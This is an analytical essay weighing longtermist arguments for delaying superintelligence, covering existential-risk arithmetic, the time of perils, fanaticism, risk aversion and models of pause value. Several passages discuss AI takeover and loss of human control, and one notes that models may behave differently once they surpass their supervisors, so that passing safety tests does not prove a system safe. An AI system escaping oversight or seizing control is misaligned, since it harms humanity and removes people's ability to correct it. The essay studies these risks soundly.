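Thorstad sets *r*, the risk of existential catastrophe per century, at 20%, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century. The expected value of the whole future is then only four times the value of a single century. If the risk is 0.1%, it is 999 times that value.

Suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving gives humanity this century and a chance of later ones, together worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Because *r* cancels, halving the risk from 20% to 10% does as much good as halving it from 2% to 1%. The first cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the future it protects is shorter in expectation because each later century still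 carries a 20% risk.

By the same formula, if *r* is 20%, surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, or the value of five centuries. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, so it justifies about five years of delay instead of 10 million. Even a delay that removed all of this century's risk would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than 100 years.

This calculation counts each year of delay as a total loss, although people would go on living during a pause. If a year of the pause were half as good as a year with superintelligence, the same cut in risk would justify a pause of ten years. If superintelligence made life hundreds of times better, a year without it would be almost a total loss by comparison, and the justified pause would again be about five years.

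A constant risk of extinction has the same effect as discounting the future, here at a little over 0.2% a year. It lowers the expected value of the future without implying that later people matter less, so a critic of longtermism can use it without defending pure time preference.

Some natural changes to the model make little difference while risk stays high. If the per-century risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth in this and every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century. Growth in value makes more difference. If the value of a century rises with the square of time, cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 when it is 0.2%. Growth therefore makes the stakes enormous mainly for people who think the world is fairly safe. It also means that a late start loses more value, so these figures do not translate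 directly into years of delay.

### Risk over a billion years

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The claim holds only for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the next billion years, but people today mostly influence the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it.

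At a risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries is about two in ten billion. To have a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about 1.8 in a million per century. That is around 100,000 times lower than the risk many longtermists estimate for this century. (The paper gives 1.6 instead of 1.8, an error that does not affect the argument.)

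Reducing one risk also does less good when others remain. Thorstad reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In the original study's most favourable model, the programme saves a year of life for 13 cents to $5. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. It rises to between $250 and $1,000 if the programme lowers biological risk only in this century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. By the same reasoning, preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth much less if a pandemic were likely to end civilization soon afterwards.

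Thorstad's conclusion is conditional. He told Pierson and Gibert on their philosophy podcast (*#18 David Thorstad*) that he does not think existential risk is very high. He is challenging people who use alarming estimates of that risk to argue that preventing catastrophe has astronomical value, because those estimates can weaken their case.

### The time of perils

Longtermists can answer that the danger is temporary. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, an idea associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, counting this one, and that the safe future after it is worth *S*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth

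*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed *v*. In the second term, *fr* is the chance that the cut saves humanity this century, and (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. *S* can be enormous if later risk is low enough.

The table shows the break-even delays this formula gives for a cut of one percentage point. It assumes that the risk is 20% per century during the perils and, as before, that delayed years are lost entirely.

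| Length of the perils | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 2 centuries | 81 years | 800 years | 8,000 years |
| 10 centuries | 18 years | 140 years | 1,300 years |
| 50 centuries | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years holds only if the perils end within a century and the risk afterwards is about one in ten million per century. If the perils last much longer, acting now loses its value. Someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a single weekend should spend heavily on safety. If the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

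Sagan was hopeful because humanity might become wise enough to handle its own power. Ord develops this into the idea that civilization as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. *High risk, low reward* replies that neither writer explains how this would reduce risk by the huge factor required. A state with 5% of the world's people already has reason to care about 5% of the harm from a catastrophe, so unity under a world government would raise its concern at most twentyfold. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves, so patience is limited too. Better institutions would also have to last. If this generation runs a one-in-ten risk, the next 100,000 generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

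Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more formal argument in 2020, using a growth model. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. In the model, risk rises at first, then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. Actual spending is likely to be too low, because every country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits the whole world.

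Space settlement would protect humanity from disasters confined to one planet. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk. A Mars colony would do little to protect humanity from a superintelligence that had conquered Earth, or from terrorists able to send a pathogen to other planets. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but settling many star systems would take millennia, and by then the perils would already have lasted too long.

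### Superintelligence as the way out

The remaining answer is superintelligence. Thorstad sets it aside in *High risk, low reward* because it raises too many separate questions, but many people worried about AI give this answer. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes their hope that an aligned AI would block misaligned ones, prevent engineered pandemics and help civilization spread into space.

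For this to work, the AI must be able to handle every other serious danger, including dangers nobody has thought of yet. It must also stay aligned indefinitely and never fall under the control of people who would misuse it. Bernard divides the full argument, from the present danger to the value of the distant future, into 18 premises. If they were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true would be about 0.6%. At 50% each, it would be about 0.0004%. Bernard warns against taking these numbers literally, because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For instance, an AI powerful enough to stop pandemics is more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival.

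The case for caution about AI and the case for eventually building it therefore often rest on the same hope. A reader of *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum essay defending the longtermist view, noted that the argument had shifted from saying that dangerous technology threatens a vast future to saying that one dangerous technology, if used well, will remove the danger from all the others. The reader expected this version to persuade fewer people, since it would not convince anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible.

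How long a delay is justified also depends on what would end the perils. If only superintelligence can end them, every year of delay prolongs them. Bernard reports that Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 3% from engineered pandemics and another 3% from unforeseen dangers of human origin, or roughly 0.06 percentage points a year together. If superintelligence would remove both risks, delaying it by more than about 16 years would increase total risk even if the delay made it one percentage point safer, however long the safe future might be. Someone who expects better institutions to end the perils without AI can support a much longer delay.

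### Uncertainty about future risk

The strongest reply to Thorstad holds even for someone who doubts that the perils will end soon. *Contra Thorstad* supposes that there is only a 10% chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping a catastrophe now. Together these reduce the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 100. If the safe future would last a billion years, a delay that cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would still be worth 100,000 years in expectation, provided it did not prolong the perils.

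When the risk per century is uncertain, the long futures dominate the expected value. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% per century, and will stay constant. The future would last five centuries on average at the higher risk and 10,000 at the lower, so its expected length is about 5,000 centuries. A cut of one percentage point is then worth about 50 centuries of delay. Averaging the two risks instead gives about 10%, which suggests an effective future of only ten centuries.

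*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique of Thorstad, applies this point to the 0.1% annual extinction risk assumed by the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. That rate gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century, which sounds reasonable, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which the essay calls intuitively much too low. Nobody knows that the risk is constant, and the danger from superintelligence may be a one-time risk during the transition to it. The essay gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the estimate was a subjective judgement.

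Past experience does little to settle how likely existential risk is to fall. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, one reader pointed out that risk cannot always have been 20% per century, or humans would not be here, so anyone who thinks it is that high now already believes something unusual has happened. The reader saw no reason to expect the risk to stay high rather than fall again. Another reader listed simple patterns under which risk would more naturally stay high, such as rare sudden jumps or a steady trend. But this reader thought such reasoning was of little use unless it considered technology carefully, since technology drives the danger. The first reader accepted part of this but still thought it wrong to put the odds of a return to safety at only one in 100,000 before looking at the evidence.

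Thorstad's models therefore show what a longtermist must assume, but they don't show that the assumption is false. To keep the break-even delay near five years, a critic would have to be almost certain that risk will never become very low, which is hard to justify. But a supporter of delay who relies on a small chance of lasting safety can no longer claim that a long future is likely if we survive this century, and needs to explain why small probabilities should guide a decision with such large downsides.

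### How many people there would be

A long future might also contain far fewer people than longtermists assume. Thorstad notes that their estimates usually describe how many people a region could support, not how many would choose to live there. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries they average well below two. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the global average settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill's estimate for 500 million years on Earth is 5 × 10¹⁶, over a million times as many.

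If the lower projection is right, the deaths during a delay are no longer negligible. With eight billion people now alive and 30 billion still to come, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 380 million lives. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points to be worthwhile.

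Groups that have many children could eventually reverse the decline, but their birth rates are falling too, and their descendants may not share their wish for large families. Technology might make parenthood easier, though washing machines and disposable nappies have not stopped birth rates from falling. *Contra Thorstad* replies, as it did about risk, that even a 1% chance of a vast population gives the future enormous expected value.

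That chance depends largely on digital minds, because their numbers would not depend on how many children people want. Thorstad agrees that digital populations designed to expand could fill much more of the available space than humans would. But misaligned AIs might create such populations too, so supporters of delay who count on digital minds must expect humans to create better ones than those AIs would.

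### Whether the future would be good

Even a long and populous future is worth protecting only if it would be good on balance. A large population does not guarantee this, because more people living in misery would make the future worse. Even if human lives are good on average, animal suffering could make the total negative. For example, if ten billion people each had a wellbeing of +1 and kept 100 billion farm animals with a wellbeing of −0.2 each, the animals' total of −20 billion would outweigh the humans' total of +10 billion.

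These numbers are invented, but Bernard considers a future of this kind possible even with aligned AI. An AI can follow its owners' wishes perfectly and still cause suffering that they do not care about. It might go on producing meat from animals for customers who preferred "natural" food. Settlers could take farms and wild ecosystems to other planets. People might also create conscious digital workers, deny them rights and exploit them for profit.

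If the expected value of the surviving future is positive but small, preventing extinction still does good, but the interests of people alive today can outweigh it. If the expected value is negative, a delay that raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91% makes the expected outcome worse, while any years it removes from the future are a small gain. A strict totalist who believed the value was negative would have no impartial reason to prevent extinction, apart from the harm to those it killed.

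An AI takeover is different because it leaves another civilization behind. If a future under human control would have a value of −1 and a future under misaligned AI a value of −3, preventing the takeover would gain 2, even though both futures are bad. Someone pessimistic about humanity can therefore still support a delay that prevents a takeover if they expect the AIs to do worse.

Longtermists usually expect the future to be good. Bernard quotes one existential-risk researcher who thinks it is "probably going to be wonderful" if humanity avoids catastrophe. Another argues that humanity will very probably fulfil its potential given enough time, because it can recover from any setback that does not destroy its ability to recover. Over the last two centuries people have become much richer and healthier, and further progress could make most lives clearly worth living. Longtermists also point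 out that far more people try to create happiness than misery for its own sake.

These are reasonable grounds for optimism about human lives, but they give less reason for optimism about other minds. The same two centuries of progress produced factory farming. Nobody designed it to make animals suffer, but its scale shows how much harm people can cause as a by-product of getting what they want. A supporter of delay who takes this seriously has reason to care what happens during a pause, since rules protecting animals and digital minds could help determine whether the future the pause preserves is worth having.

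## Tiny probabilities and effects that cannot be predicted

Even if humanity will probably die out within a few centuries, a small chance of a very long future can make preventing extinction enormously valuable in expectation. Some critics think it irrational to base any decision on such small chances. Others object that nobody can foresee how an action taken now will affect the world in a thousand years. These objections are separate. Someone might know that an action has exactly a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing vast good, or might be certain that a treaty would change history but have no idea whether it would do so for the better.

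### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion and values the money at one happy day, so a promise of more than 10 quadrillion happy days gives the trade positive expected value. The mugger makes such a promise, and Pascal, who always maximizes expected value, hands over the wallet. According to the EA Forum's article *Pascal's mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier described a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

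*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a mugger who relies on the familiar estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth rather than on magic. On that estimate, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction is worth ten lives.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability, however tiny, some larger benefit at that probability would be better. In Wilkinson's example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or pay for research on computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

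Most people are unwilling to trade a near-certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard such trades are to avoid. Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. He then offers 100 years if you let him cut the probability by another 0.1%, and so on. Each swap looks excellent. But after 50,000 swaps, your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die without gaining any extra life.

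A theory of value can take one of three forms. Under a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, all the swaps are acceptable. Under a timid theory, some swap is unacceptable no matter how large the prize grows. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Timidity has strange results. Suppose a theory caps the value of extra life, and ten billion happy years comes very close to the cap. Consider two bets on a coin flip. The first gives ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The theory ranks the first bet higher, because the extra second of misery subtracts more value than the extra happy years add.

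Another timid approach ignores probabilities below some threshold, such as one in 100,000. But a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff can still outweigh any guaranteed benefit, which is hardly less fanatical. Like a ceiling on value, other timid theories can make today's choices depend on how well people lived in ancient societies.

Recklessness is no easier to accept. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit, even a certain one. Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay would be almost irrelevant to such a person. They would have to ask whether slowing AI made infinite value more or less likely, and nobody knows how to answer that.

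Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He also distrusts the intuition against it, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons not to dismiss a 1% risk from AI, but weaker reasons to accept a gamble at one in 10¹⁰⁰, because that probability is far outside the range the experiments covered.

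### Donors and treaties

How much this dispute matters for AI depends on who is making the decision. If $1 billion cuts existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, then a $100,000 donation cuts it by one in a billion. A treaty that lowered the risk from 10% to 8% would have a one-in-50 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People insure their homes against much less likely events, so it would not be fanatical for a government to act on a one-in-50 chance.

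Even the donor is in a better position than Pascal, because small effects from many donors add up. The EA Forum article compares work on such causes to voting, where each person has a tiny chance of deciding the result. If a million donors each cut the risk by a billionth, together they would cut it by 0.1 percentage points. But if a million people paid Bostrom's mugger, the chance that he repaid any of them would still be at most about one in ten billion.

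*Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) argues that it is difficult to find a view that undermines the main longtermist projects without also undermining the case for wearing seatbelts, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo adds that, while the theory remains so controversial, it would be naive to make preventing extinction the priority even at odds of one in a quadrillion.

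Refusing to act on small probabilities can mean ignoring extremely unlikely outcomes or ignoring tiny chances of *making a difference*. Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism survives the refusal, according to a forum summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. It can survive under the more defensible rule that Beckstead and Thomas describe, which is to ignore the very best and very worst outcomes of a choice when they are extremely unlikely. If humanity has a 90% chance of a vast future and a 10% chance of extinction, neither outcome is unlikely enough to ignore, so a donor who follows this rule still counts a billionth added to the 90%. The same donor ignores the mugger's reward because it is so improbable. A donor who instead ignores tiny chances of making a difference would keep the money in both cases.

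This defence clears large institutions of fanaticism only if a vast future is itself reasonably likely. If humanity, even after surviving AI, has a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the treaty would have a one-in-five-billion chance of securing that future. A government that adopted it for that reason would be gambling as wildly as the donor.

### Risk aversion

Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing catastrophe, but Pettigrew (2024), in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Most actions that make a long happy future more likely also make a long miserable one more likely, though by less. Extinction is worse than the happy future but better than the miserable one, so someone who particularly wants to avoid the worst outcome may prefer extinction.

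Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a happy future worth +1 and a 30% chance of leading to a miserable one worth −1, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.4. One simple risk-averse rule squares the probability of the better outcome and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. The happy future then has a weight of 0.49 and the miserable one 0.51, so survival is worth −0.02, which is less than extinction. If the miserable future were ten times as bad, a 5% chance of it would be enough to make survival worse than extinction under this rule.

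Pettigrew also argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. He leaves open whether people should accept the conclusion or take it as proof that one of the moral premises is wrong.

One reply is that morality does not require so much caution. If the reason to be cautious is respect for other people's attitudes to risk, the rule is very hard to apply to future people, because choices made now affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Another reply is that even risk-averse people need not conclude that they should hasten extinction, because they might do better to make miserable futures less likely. That seems right when they have a way to do so, and a pause might provide one, for example by giving governments time to protect digital minds.

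Whether risk aversion supports a delay depends on which catastrophe the delay would prevent. If AI would otherwise kill everyone and leave nothing behind, the delay replaces some of the probability of extinction with a mixture of good and terrible futures, and Pettigrew's argument counts against it. If an AI takeover would instead lead to suffering on a vast scale, the delay removes some of the worst outcomes, and risk aversion strengthens the case for it.

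### How effects fade

The other worry, that effects cannot be predicted, would remain even if everyone agreed about small probabilities. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) notes that in one well-known body of research, the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance within about five years but stayed above it. He knows of no comparable set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Some lasting effects are easy to predict but don't matter. For example, a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years.

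Tarsney compares two uses of $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing existential catastrophe raises humanity's probability of surviving the next thousand years by an amount *p*. He makes an assumption deliberately unfavourable to longtermism, that devoting all human labour to this goal for the whole thousand years would raise that probability by only one percentage point. The $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

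Later events can cancel whatever the money achieves. A catastrophe might destroy the civilization that the grant saved. Or, if humanity had died out without the grant, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that the effect lasts *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

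If humanity stays on Earth and each year of civilization is worth *v*, the grant is worth roughly *pv*/*r*, provided civilization would not reach its natural end first. Tarsney also models a civilization that starts settling other stars in a thousand years, spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and supports 300 million people around an average star. The value of this civilization grows roughly with the cube of time, so the value of the grant is far more sensitive to *r* than if humanity stays on Earth. The table gives the value of the existential-risk grant as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

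| Average time until an event cancels the effect | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, preventing catastrophe is the better use of the money if cancelling events occur less often than about once in 7,400 years. Without settlement, they must occur less often than about once in 83 million years, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. But the assumed reduction in risk, *p*, may be far too low. If $1 million cut the risk by one in ten billion, and civilization on Earth became 100 times as valuable as today, preventing catastrophe would be the better use of the money even if a cancelling event occurred about once every 170 years.

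Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and this uncertainty strengthens the longtermist argument. Even if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events would then be as rare as once in a million years, the existential-risk grant is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant. Adding small chances of faster spacecraft and of stars surrounded by computers running happy minds raises the multiple to 160 billion.

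Tarsney's result implies that the fading of effects does not defeat longtermism for someone willing to maximize expected value. But on some plausible views about the future, nearly all the value of the longtermist grant depends on unlikely assumptions whose joint probability could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more optimistic views, one would have to ignore probabilities of 10⁻⁸ or more to prefer the health grant. This answer to the worry about prediction therefore brings back the worry about fanaticism, and the case is borderline under Tarsney's own preferred theory for limiting fanaticism.

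A delay could do much better than the grant because its *p* could be far larger. If a treaty cuts existential risk by one percentage point, its *p* is half a trillion times the one in Tarsney's example. Even if humanity never leaves Earth or creates digital minds, and a cancelling event comes every 10,000 years on average, the effective length of the future is about 10,000 years, and the cut would offset about 100 years of delay. If superintelligence would also have prevented every death during the wait, the figure falls to about 56 years. If, in addition, a cancelling event comes every 1,000 years on average, it falls to between five and six years.

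Effects on institutions probably fade faster than effects on survival. Tarsney points out that later generations can often undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if earlier generations fail to. Someone who supports a pause because it would produce better laws therefore needs a reason to expect those laws to last, such as a coming lock-in.

### Whether anyone can predict what a delay would do

Barnett draws a much stronger conclusion from the difficulty of forecasting, arguing in his 2026 essay against the longtermist case for delay that people can reliably predict only near-term consequences. Housing experts have a great deal of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years. Almost nobody would support a devastating war because a calculation promised enormous benefits over the next billion years. Barnett thinks people should be just as reluctant to accept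 a delay that harms those now alive, so he asks its supporters to show that its effects would last.

Housing laws are an imperfect comparison because predicting their effects in a thousand years requires following a long chain of later decisions. If a delay stops AI from killing everyone in the next few decades, its main lasting effect is that people exist, and no one needs to predict what they will decide. The difficult part is predicting, in the near term, whether the delay would prevent those deaths.

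Barnett's demand is harder to meet when the feared outcome is an AI takeover than when it is the extinction of all intelligent life. If AIs would take control a century later anyway, then in Tarsney's terms that later event cancels the effect of the delay. Supporters of delay would also have to predict what AIs and humans would each do with the future, which is much harder than predicting that dead people will not come back.

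People should apply the same standard of evidence to arguments for and against delay. In June 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin complained about counting benefits in the very long run but not harms on the same timescale. A supporter of delay who counts the trillions of lives that a safer transition might save must also count the chance that a pause becomes permanent. If a pause cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point but has a one-in-200 chance of ending in an equally bad permanent stagnation, the risk of stagnation cancels half the gain. Likewise, someone who dismisses the long-run loss from extinction as speculative cannot appeal to thousands of years of prosperity under advanced AI.

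The possibility that a policy will do harm instead of good matters most when the probabilities are tiny. A policy with a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe is still worthwhile if it has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad one, and evidence might show which chance is larger. But no evidence could distinguish a two-in-a-billion chance of helping from a three-in-a-billion chance of doing harm. An action justified only by a tiny chance of helping may therefore have negative expected value without anyone being able to tell.

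### Defending a delay without tiny probabilities

Someone who refuses to act on very small probabilities has to give up some of the best-known longtermist claims. They can't say that a ten-year delay is justified if it cuts existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or rely on a remote chance that humanity will fill the galaxies with digital minds. They can still use two other kinds of argument.

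The first argument counts only people alive today, as Barnett does, so a delay is justified only if it cuts the risk of human extinction by nearly 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts. The argument requires no forecast beyond the next few decades, but it rarely supports long pauses.

The other argument adds a future of moderate length. Suppose that if humanity survives AI, it has a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 90% chance of lasting only a century. With eight billion people alive at a time, about 87 billion future lives are at stake in expectation. A ten-year treaty that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points would save about 1.7 billion of them. The losses would equal about 1.4 billion lives, from 620 million deaths during the wait and 800 million lives' worth of lost time.

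The treaty narrowly passes the test, and the smallest probability involved is the one-in-500 chance that it secures the longer future. It would fail if it cut the risk by only one point. A supporter who argues this way has to defend an estimate of how much risk the delay would remove, because the size of the future can no longer make up for a weak estimate.

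## How much risk a delay removes, and when to delay

Whether a delay would lower the overall risk of existential catastrophe depends on how quickly research can make superintelligence safer and on what else might go wrong in the meantime.

### Transition risk and background risk

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could have a dangerous operation. Each day without it brings a small chance of a fatal heart attack, and those chances add up. The operation is far more likely to kill the patient than any single day of waiting, but the patient takes that risk only once. A more skilful surgeon may become available if the patient waits.

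Background risk accumulates with every year of waiting, while transition risk does not grow just because people postpone the transition. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling background risk "state risk" and transition risk "step risk".

The distinction leads to a rule for when to stop waiting. Let *a* be the transition risk if people launch superintelligence now, and *a′* the risk if they launch it in a year. Let *b* be the background risk during that year, assuming that superintelligence would have removed it, and *w* the share of the future's value lost by starting a year late. Launching now has an expected value of (1 − *a*)*V*, and waiting a year has one of (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)(1 − *a′*)*V*. Because *b* and *w* are small, waiting is better when

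*a* − *a′* > (*b* + *w*)(1 − *a′*).

If transition risk is low, 1 − *a′* is close to 1. People should then keep waiting as long as another year lowers transition risk by more than that year's background risk plus the waste. The waste is negligible, at about 0.0000007 percentage points a year for a billion-year future on Earth, even counting everyone who dies during the wait. If transition risk is high, a smaller reduction justifies waiting, because background risk threatens a future that the launch would probably destroy anyway. The rule counts only the next year's reduction, so it can end a delay too soon if safety research is about to speed up.

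Ord's estimates in *The precipice* suggest that *b* is about 7% a century, or 0.07 percentage points a year if the risk is spread evenly. Nearly all of it comes from the engineered pandemics and unforeseen human dangers discussed earlier. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 essay, also reports Ord's figure of about 1 in 1,000 a century for nuclear war, and similar figures for climate change and other environmental damage.

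The essay's author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point. On these numbers, a year's delay would reduce transition risk by 14 times as much as it added in background risk, so the world should wait the full 50 years until the alignment problem was solved. This conclusion depends on the one-point figure, which has little support. The assumption of steady progress is also optimistic, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first.

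The table below assumes instead that each year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining transition risk. It starts from a transition risk of 20% and gives the number of years a totalist should wait.

| Share of remaining transition risk removed each year | Wait if background risk is 0.07 points a year | Wait if background risk is 0.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 112 years | None |
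| 3% | 72 years | 11 years |
| 10% | 32 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 5 years |

On Ord's figures, it is worth waiting decades to remove the last few percentage points of risk. With the higher background risk, waiting is pointless if research is very slow, because removing 1% of a 20% risk each year lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points.

Background risk during a pause could well exceed Ord's figures. Bostrom warns that AI just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make new bioweapons or help trigger a major war, and a pause would prolong the time in which this could happen. But some of the background risk Ord estimates comes from inventing dangerous technology rather than from the passage of time. A pause that also slowed the relevant biological research would postpone that danger without adding to it.

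### What has to improve during a delay

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that developing AI safely requires three abilities. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

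A delay is a form of capability restraint, and it reduces transition risk only if people use the time for safety progress or risk evaluation. Safety progress lowers *a* directly, while better risk evaluation helps people judge how high *a* is. If a new system is equally likely to carry a 2% or a 38% risk, launching it without knowing which means accepting a 20% risk. If evaluators can find out, developers can launch the system at once if the risk is 2% and keep working on it if the risk is 38%.

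Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. If the risk stayed fixed, a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would do so 33% of the time. A system with an 80% chance would almost never pass all five. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but passing them doesn't confirm that a system is safe. They still improve the decision about when to launch, because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

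Another weakness of real tests is that researchers can run them only on systems that exist. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that current evidence comes from models still below human level in important respects, and that models may behave differently once they surpass their supervisors. He gave an example from DeepMind in about 2022, where researchers had trained a model to answer factual questions without racism. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The example shows that good behaviour on one kind of task does not always carry over to another, though the model was much weaker than today's and Irving accepts that better models may generalize better.

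Carlsmith argues that people who oppose restraint, but admit that humanity might need it to survive, are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. The same reasoning applies to people who support a delay if a pandemic that superintelligence would have prevented might kill everyone first. The argument works better for what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes" than for delay itself. Building the brakes means gaining the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears, which is valuable even to someone who would not slow down today.

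An agreement to delay also needs a way to end. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Acting on the stopping rule requires green-lighting, but this is harder to arrange between countries because the evaluators might need to see algorithms that each government wants to keep secret.

### What a month of pause is worth

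*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to estimate the value of each month of a pause. The model covers a leading AI developer's progress from the first system that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months in the model and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

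The developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already, is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger added by each unit of new capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion. The cumulative hazard *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% probability corresponds to *H* = 1.386.

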